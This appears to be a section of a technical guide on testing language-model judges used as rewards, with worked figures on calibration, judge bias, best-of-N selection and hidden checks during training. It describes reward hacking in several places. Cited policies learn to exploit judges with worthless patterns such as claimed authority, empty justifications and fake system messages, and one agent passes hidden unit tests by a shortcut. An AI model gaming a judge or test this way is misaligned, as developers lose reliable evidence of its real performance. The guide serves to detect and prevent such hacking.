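For ratings on a scale such as 1 to 5, a developer can use conformal prediction, which turns the judge's past errors into an interval around each new rating. The simplest version needs a sample of answers that humans have rated and a target, such as intervals that contain the human rating 90% of the time. With 99 rated answers, the developer sorts the absolute differences between the judge's ratings and the human ones and takes the 90th smallest, since 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. If that difference is 1.2, a judge's rating of 4 becomes an interval from 2.8 to 5.2, which contains the whole-number ratings 3, 4 and 5.

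The guarantee holds for any judge, but the intervals are wide when the judge is poor. It requires exchangeability, meaning that swapping labelled answers with new ones would not change their joint distribution. Answers from a harder set of questions or a different policy break this condition. The guarantee is also an average over all answers, so coverage can be much lower among the answers the judge rates highest, which are the ones training rewards.

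*Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine methods for predicting an interval that contains the human rating, using summaries and reasoning tasks. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, intervals for a summary's factual consistency could be as narrow as 0.7 points while covering the human rating about 91% of the time. For coherence, the methods that reached 90% coverage needed intervals about 2.9 points wide, out of a possible 4. On sets of about 200 reasoning examples, some intervals were 3.9 points wide, almost the whole scale, and one method's coverage fell to 69%. A developer can conclude from an interval that wide that the rating carries little information, but can't turn the interval into a better reward.

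Sheng and colleagues also found that the middle of the interval was often closer to the human rating than the judge's original score was. Showing the judge the interval and asking it to rate again didn't reliably help.

### Calibrated judges that are still biased

A judge can be well calibrated on ordinary answers and still react strongly to features unrelated to quality. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested eight typed decision models, which are mostly language models adapted to return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. They are attractive as judges because they cost far less than ordinary language models. Each model compared pairs of answers, then the same pairs with one irrelevant change, such as a fake citation or a claim that most people preferred one answer.

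On questions with a definite answer, six of the eight models had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.08 or less. But when the better answer was rewritten in an emotional tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Tone may not explain the whole drop, because GPT-4 Turbo did the rewriting and may also have made the answers less clear. On a second set of questions, from public training datasets that label one answer in each pair as preferred, ECE ranged from 0.07 to 0.25, and the better-calibrated models were no less biased than the others.

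High confidence only partly protected a verdict from being reversed. In most of the tests, the change reversed 30% of the verdicts that a model had given with a probability below 0.6, but just 3% of those above 0.9. The exceptions were emotional tone and fake citations in the better answer, which reversed even confident verdicts. The models were less likely to choose an answer with a fake citation, so adding one to the worse answer raised a typical model's accuracy from 66% to 81%, while adding one to the better answer cut it to 41%. Testing citations only in worse answers would have made this bias look like better judgment.

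Biases that never reverse a verdict can still affect training. With several of the changes, a typical model kept its verdict on 19% to 24% of the pairs while its probability moved by more than 0.10. Lukassen and colleagues point out that this matters if the probability serves as a reward, because the policy can gain from a feature that looks harmless in an accuracy test. A developer can look for such features by adding them to answers already labelled correct or wrong and comparing the judge's scores before and after.

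### When the judge is replaced

An audit applies to one judge, and a newer or larger model isn't always better. Yang and colleagues compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 models on the same answers. Going from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7% on LLMBar, the set of misleading answer pairs described earlier, and also helped on Chatbot Arena. No other step to the next Qwen3 size or MiniMax release produced a statistically reliable gain, and no judge was best on all four datasets.

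Stronger judges were less biased, but still biased. Swapping the order of two answers changed 32% of verdicts from the smallest Qwen3 judge and 14.7% from the newest MiniMax model. Replacing a judge can also reverse a bias. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded answers, while judges released in 2026 marked them down. If a developer switched from GPT-3.5 Turbo to one of the newer judges during training, the policy would lose reward for the padding it had just learned to add.

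How much a better judge helps also depends on the policy. *Variation in Verification* compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as filters for maths answers. GPT-4o's advantage shrank on the easiest and hardest problems, and when the answers came from strong models, because both judges then missed most of the mistakes.

Testing a replacement takes little work once the labelled sample exists, since the labels don't depend on the judge. The developer runs the new judge on the same answers and counts those on which the two judges differ. Suppose the new judge rejects 15 wrong answers that the old one accepted, and accepts 5 that the old one rejected. If the judges were equally lenient, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time, so even these 20 differing verdicts are fairly good evidence that the new judge is stricter. The developer also has to compare the judges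 on the correct answers, because a judge that rejects more correct answers as well as more wrong ones may have a lower J than the one it replaces.

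## Testing the judge under selection pressure and during training

Error rates from a fixed sample can understate the risk, because selection and training both favour the answers the judge scores highest, and these include a disproportionate share of its errors. If a judge has an independent 30% chance of accepting each wrong answer, the chance that it accepts at least one of 16 wrong answers is 1 − 0.7¹⁶, or 99.7%. A much stricter judge is also likely to accept a wrong answer if it judges enough of them.

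| FPR | Accepts at least one of 16 wrong answers | Accepts at least one of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15% | 47% |
| 0.05 | 56% | 96% |
| 0.30 | 99.7% | almost 100% |

These figures assume independent errors. A judge that accepts every wrong answer to 30% of the questions and rejects every wrong answer to the rest also has an FPR of 0.30, but it would accept wrong answers on only 30% of the questions, however many answers it saw for each. Real judges fall somewhere between these two cases, so a developer has to measure how quickly the share of questions with an accepted wrong answer grows as the judge sees more answers per question.

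### Best-of-N as a cheap stress test

Best-of-N selection applies selection pressure to a judge without any training. The developer samples, say, 16 answers to each of at least 100 questions and runs both the judge and a trusted test on every answer. The developer can then use the judge's verdicts to work out which answer it would have picked from every possible set of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 candidates, so the smaller sets need no new samples.

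Suppose 4 of the 16 answers to a question are correct, and the judge accepts 8 answers, 3 of them correct. If the developer picks at random among the accepted answers, the results are:

| Candidates | Chance that the judge accepts the pick | Chance that the pick is correct | Judge-truth gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25.0% | +0.25 |
| 4 | 96% | 36.5% | +0.60 |
| 16 | 100% | 37.5% | +0.63 |

This judge is useful, with a J of 0.33 and picks that are better than random. The gap still more than doubles, because a large set nearly always contains something the judge will accept. A growing gap alone therefore doesn't rule out a judge. It is a worse sign if the pass rate climbs while true accuracy stays the same.

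Zhou found that pattern in the LiveCodeBench selection test described earlier, when Qwen3-1.7B judged its own programs. As the number of candidates increased from 1 to 16, the gap grew from 0.20 to 0.588, while the share of selected programs that passed the hidden tests rose from 27% to 29%.

The judge's error rates on single programs suggested that selection would work better than it did. Its FPR was 0.445 and its J was 0.436. If those rates had held on every problem, and the correct programs had been spread evenly across problems, selection would have raised true passes to about 42%. Either the policy's correct programs were concentrated on a few problems, which left little room for selection to help, or the judge was mostly distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, which doesn't help it choose between programs for the same problem.

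To separate these explanations, a developer needs to know how well a perfect judge would have done. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measures this as recovery:

recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best candidates − quality of random picks)

In the 16-answer example, recovery is (37.5 − 25) / (100 − 25), or 17%. Landesberg had GPT-5 score four chatbot answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt, and recovery was 21%. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores on a 0–100 scale, so two-thirds of the pairs tied. When it compared two answers directly, recovery on those pairs rose from 21% to 61%. However, the pairs included 500 very easy ones, and direct comparison did not always help with four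 candidates.

Selection from larger sets can also work well. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), the gain over a single answer grew from 7.8 points with 4 candidates to 17.2 points with 40. But gpt-oss-120b graded the selected answers, and one of the two judges was a smaller model from the same family, so some of the gain may reflect preferences they share. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) reports that judges were less accurate at picking a verified answer from among four to seven flawed ones than at picking it over a single flawed answer. Some of that drop is unavoidable because each extra candidate gives the judge another chance to make a mistake.

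A good best-of-N result is evidence only about answers that the policy already gives fairly often. If the policy writes one kind of empty answer once in 1,000 samples, a set of 16 samples contains such an answer only 1.6% of the time. A training run that samples 256 answers per step would produce one about every four steps, and could then reinforce it.

### A risk score from two numbers

Zhou also proposes a score for ranking judges and policies before training:

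risk score = FPR × (1 − accuracy)

The score is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted by the judge. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K with its reasoning suppressed, the score was 0.65 × 0.79, or 0.51. Training widened its judge-truth gap to 0.74. Llama-3.1-8B accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers, so its score was at most 0.13, and its gap grew much less. The score was also low in the two settings where Qwen3-4B was usually right, step-by-step maths and TruthfulQA, and neither developed a large gap.

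The score is less useful for finer comparisons. Zhou ran the same self-judging experiment with four sizes of Qwen3 on 128 GSM8K questions. The risk scores in this table follow from the reported error rates and accuracies.

| Policy and self-judge | FPR before | Accuracy before | Risk score | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.673 | 0.180 | 0.55 | 0.635 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.652 | 0.305 | 0.45 | 0.609 |
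| Qwen3-14B | 0.608 | 0.422 | 0.35 | 0.531 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.441 | 0.320 | 0.30 | 0.620 |

Qwen3-8B had the lowest score but the second-largest gap. The correct rankings are also weaker evidence than they look, because when a judge rejects few correct answers, the score is almost the same as the gap before training and so partly predicts a gap that already exists. The score also can't predict chance differences between runs. Gemma's five runs all started from the same score, and the policy exploited the judge in three of them. A rare trigger adds almost nothing to the score, even if the policy later uses it in every answer.

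### Predicting which loophole a policy will find first

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, look at each loophole separately. Training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it, so they multiply the two rates to get the pattern's exposure, the number of rewards it can expect per training step:

exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the pattern × share of those the judge accepts

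Their runs sampled 256 answers per step. In one run, 2.13% of the policy's answers claimed authority ("After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct"), and the judge accepted 61% of them, an exposure of about 3.3 accepted answers per step. Another 0.59% offered an empty justification, and the judge accepted 90% of those, an exposure of about 1.4. The policy exploited the first pattern even though the judge was more lenient towards the second.

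Lyu and colleagues trained a policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with GRPO on maths problems, using judges that were given the correct answers. They studied 14 kinds of worthless answer, including a lone opening brace, the words "Thought process:" and a fake system message. The policy almost never wrote these by itself (19 times in 174,760 samples), so the team planted them. Before GRPO, they fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of them with each pattern. They made three starting policies this way, with each pattern at a different dose in each policy. Planted answers made up about a quarter of the examples overall.

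The team then measured how often the judge accepted each pattern on 471 problems and how often the policy wrote it in 4,000 samples. It recorded the exposures before training began. It counted a pattern as exploited when the share of answers that contained the pattern and passed the judge despite being wrong rose by at least five percentage points at two consecutive evaluations.

The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. The last column of the table gives the probability that each measure ranks an exploited pattern above an unexploited one, calculated on 24 of the runs, where guessing would score 0.5.

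| Measure | Runs where the top-ranked pattern was the first exploited | Exploited pattern ranked higher |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| The judge's FPR on the pattern | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| How often the policy writes the pattern | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | – | 0.379 |

The FPR alone predicted well which patterns were at risk of exploitation, but poorly which would be exploited first. In five of the 12 runs, the first pattern exploited had neither the highest FPR nor the highest frequency.

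A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers can't rank the worthless patterns within a run, and it ranked the judges in the wrong order. R1-Distill-Verifier, with a balanced accuracy of 0.979, was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems. The model it was built from had a balanced accuracy of 0.933 and was exploited in only one. Ordinary answers rarely contain the worthless patterns, so accuracy on them is a poor guide to whether a judge will accept answers that do.

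The policy also exploited the judge more often on hard problems. It did so in 12 of 21 runs on problems that it had originally solved once or twice in eight attempts, and in none of the 12 runs on problems it had solved five to seven times. The likely reason is that GRPO scores each answer relative to other answers to the same problem. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard problems, so an accepted exploit had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. They accepted nearly two-thirds of the answers to easy problems, so the advantage was only 0.7 to 0.8. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, which may explain part of the difference.

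Lyu and colleagues then made predictions for ten more runs. In six, they planted only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and chose them so that exposure disagreed with either the FPR or frequency. The pattern with the higher exposure came first every time. In the other four runs, they blocked one pattern by rule, as a developer might after finding a loophole. Exposure correctly predicted the result in three of the four, and the FPR in none. Blocking the pattern that had previously come first delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps, because the policy began exploiting another.

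Exposure also gives a rough estimate of when exploitation will begin, since doubling it roughly halved the number of steps beforehand. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 spread rapidly in the main runs. Of the 13 runs on hard problems in which at least one pattern reached that level, 12 ended in exploitation.

Exposure does not predict later exploits. In six runs, a second pattern spread after the first, and three of these later patterns had started with an exposure below 1.5. In all six, the judge accepted the second pattern more often than the first. Once one exploit makes up most of a group, its acceptance rate becomes the group average, and GRPO rewards only a pattern that the judge accepts more often. At that stage, a pattern's FPR is a better predictor than its exposure, provided the policy still produces the pattern.

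The study involved one small policy, 14 known patterns and 300 training steps, and the 12 runs with exploitation came from only three starting policies. In the control runs, which had no planted patterns, the policy exploited nothing. The results therefore show which loophole a policy is likely to exploit first once several are common enough, but not how often loopholes become common on their own. A larger model may produce the known patterns more often or find others not on the list. Complete, plausible but wrong solutions, like those Qwen3-4B learned to write on GSM8K, are especially hard to list in advance. One way to look for new patterns is to read the wrong answers that the judge selects in a best-of-N test and measure the exposure of any feature they share.

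A prediction also applies only to the training set-up for which it was made. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming tasks with two known loopholes and no language-model judge. A policy that hacked more often before training did not always reach a 50% hacking rate sooner. The learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of answers per problem also affected the timing. Their simulator, trained on ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, predicted when hacking typically began in a 4-billion-parameter model with an error of 11.3%. Training the simulator required a reliable hack detector, which a developer who relies on a judge may not have.

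### Running a hidden check during training

A hidden check is a trusted test of correctness that neither the judge nor the policy sees and that never serves as a reward. It needs only a small share of the prompts:

1. Before training, set aside a few hundred prompts, with enough hard ones among them, and never use them for rewards.
2. Every 10 to 25 steps, have the current policy write new answers to them.
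3. Run the training judge on those answers with exactly the prompt and settings that produce the reward.
4. Label the same answers with the trusted test.
5. Record the pass rate, accuracy, judge-truth gap, FPR and J, each with an interval, and save the model.

The answers need new labels at each checkpoint, because the old labels belong to answers that the policy no longer gives. This takes almost no work with an answer key or unit tests, but if people do the labeling, 300 prompts at 20 checkpoints require 6,000 labels. It takes less work to save all the answers but label only those from the first checkpoint, the latest and one in between, then label the rest if those three checkpoints differ.

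With 300 prompts and an accuracy of 40%, the margin of error for accuracy is about 5.5 points. For J, it is about 0.08 if the judge has a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.50. Small changes between two checkpoints are therefore weak evidence of a real difference, although using the same prompts every time removes some of the noise.

The pass rate and accuracy should rise together. If only the pass rate rises, the policy is probably learning to satisfy the judge. A falling J is harder to interpret because a better policy's mistakes can also be harder to catch. While accuracy is still rising, a lower J is a reason to check more often rather than to stop training.

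Kenton and colleagues tracked a related measure, the Matthews correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth:

correlation = J × √[accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / (pass rate × (1 − pass rate))]

The correlation is 0.47 in the earlier example of 100 answers, where J is 0.45. Without a critic, it fell steadily during training. A weakened judge that read a critique and a rebuttal started with a lower correlation than the normal judge that read only a critique. Its correlation fell at a similar rate, though, and the policy ended up almost as accurate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the level, although a low level slows learning.

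A hidden check can also fail. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking in programming, used a second set of unit tests hidden from the model. In three cases, Claude Code running Sonnet 4 used a shortcut that passed both sets because the test cases for that problem were poorly distributed. Tests from the same source tend to have the same gaps, so it helps to take the hidden tests from a different source.

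### A stopping rule fixed in advance

Setting a stopping rule before training avoids a later argument over whether a bad result on the hidden check is noise, which is easy to claim while the reward is still climbing. One reasonable rule is to stop when accuracy is clearly below its best value at two consecutive checks while the pass rate is level or rising, and then return to the best saved model.

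Waiting for a second consecutive bad result prevents many false alarms. If each check had an independent 5% chance of a bad result, 30 checks would produce at least one 79% of the time, but two in a row only about 7% of the time. The real chance of two in a row is probably higher, because consecutive checks use the same prompts and similar models.

The best of 30 saved models will also look better than it is, because its top score is partly due to chance. To correct for this, the developer can choose the model using half of the hidden prompts and measure its accuracy on the other half.

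Training against a judge for too long can make a model's answers much worse. *Rubric Dropout* describes a training run on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same answers every 20 steps as a stronger check. The score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. On science questions, the score from Claude fell by about 22 points from its peak. In both cases, a developer who saw only the training reward would have kept the last model.

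### What can replace the check on open-ended tasks

Careful human labelling is the closest thing to a trusted test on open-ended tasks. Most developers can afford it for only a few checkpoints, so they need a cheaper test for the rest.

One option is a stronger judge from a different model family. In *Rubric Dropout*, Claude cost about 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, which was affordable for occasional checks but not for every reward. The paper looks for the point where the two judges' score curves separate and does not interpret the size of the gap, since one judge may simply be stricter. A constant bias can't make one curve fall while the other rises, but errors that change along with the policy can. If both scores keep rising, the result is even less conclusive, because the policy may have learned to fool both judges, as happened to gpt-oss-120b in the experiment by Liu and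 colleagues.

Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three strong models to grade answers to 300 prompts every 25 training steps. Measured against human grades, the panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to criteria met and criteria missed and has a maximum of 100. Human graders agree with each other about as closely, so the panel is a reasonable substitute for them on ordinary answers. But the comparison does not show how accurately the panel grades answers from a policy trained against a judge for hundreds of steps. A panel that uses the training rubric also can't detect what the rubric leaves out, so it should make some of its comparisons without the rubric.

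Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no second judge. The policy writes ten answers to each question with the rubric in its prompt. The method then compares how likely the policy finds those answers with and without the rubric:

self-internalization gap = average over tokens of [log P(token | question) − log P(token | question, rubric)]

The value is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write the same things without the rubric as with it. In four training runs, its correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training judge's own score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it never signalled when to stop. The measure could be a cheap way to decide when to pay for human labels, but it can't replace them, because a policy that has fully learned a bad rubric would also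 score close to zero.

Automatic detectors are another option. Gupta and Joshi report that an auditing agent with no access to the judge identified all six runs in which Wang and colleagues had induced hacking with planted biases. In synthetic tests on programming agents, however, another detector scored at most 0.4 out of 1 on hacks that involved the meaning of the work. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a statistical sign of hacking to decide when to stop training Llama 2 7B, and the resulting model won more comparisons. GPT-4 both identified the hacking and judged those comparisons, so the evidence still depends on a language-model judge.

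None of these substitutes is reliable enough on its own to justify a long run. They are more useful for stopping one early, since a false alarm wastes some training time while a missed exploit can ruin the model. Even if a substitute shows no problem, people should still label a sample of recent answers before the run continues much further.

### Results that should rule out a judge

The thresholds here are rules of thumb from small experiments. A developer should not use a judge as a reward, or should stop a run that already does, if any of the following is true:

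- On the hard questions in the training set, the interval for J includes zero.
- Between 1 and 16 candidates, the pass rate climbs but the accuracy of the selected answers does not, even though the candidates included correct answers.
- The judge accepts a worthless pattern more often than it accepts the policy's ordinary answers, and the policy writes that pattern often enough to earn about one reward per step.
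- Nobody can provide a check that is independent of both the judge and its rubric, even for a few hundred answers.
- At two consecutive hidden checks, accuracy is clearly below its best value while the pass rate is level or rising.
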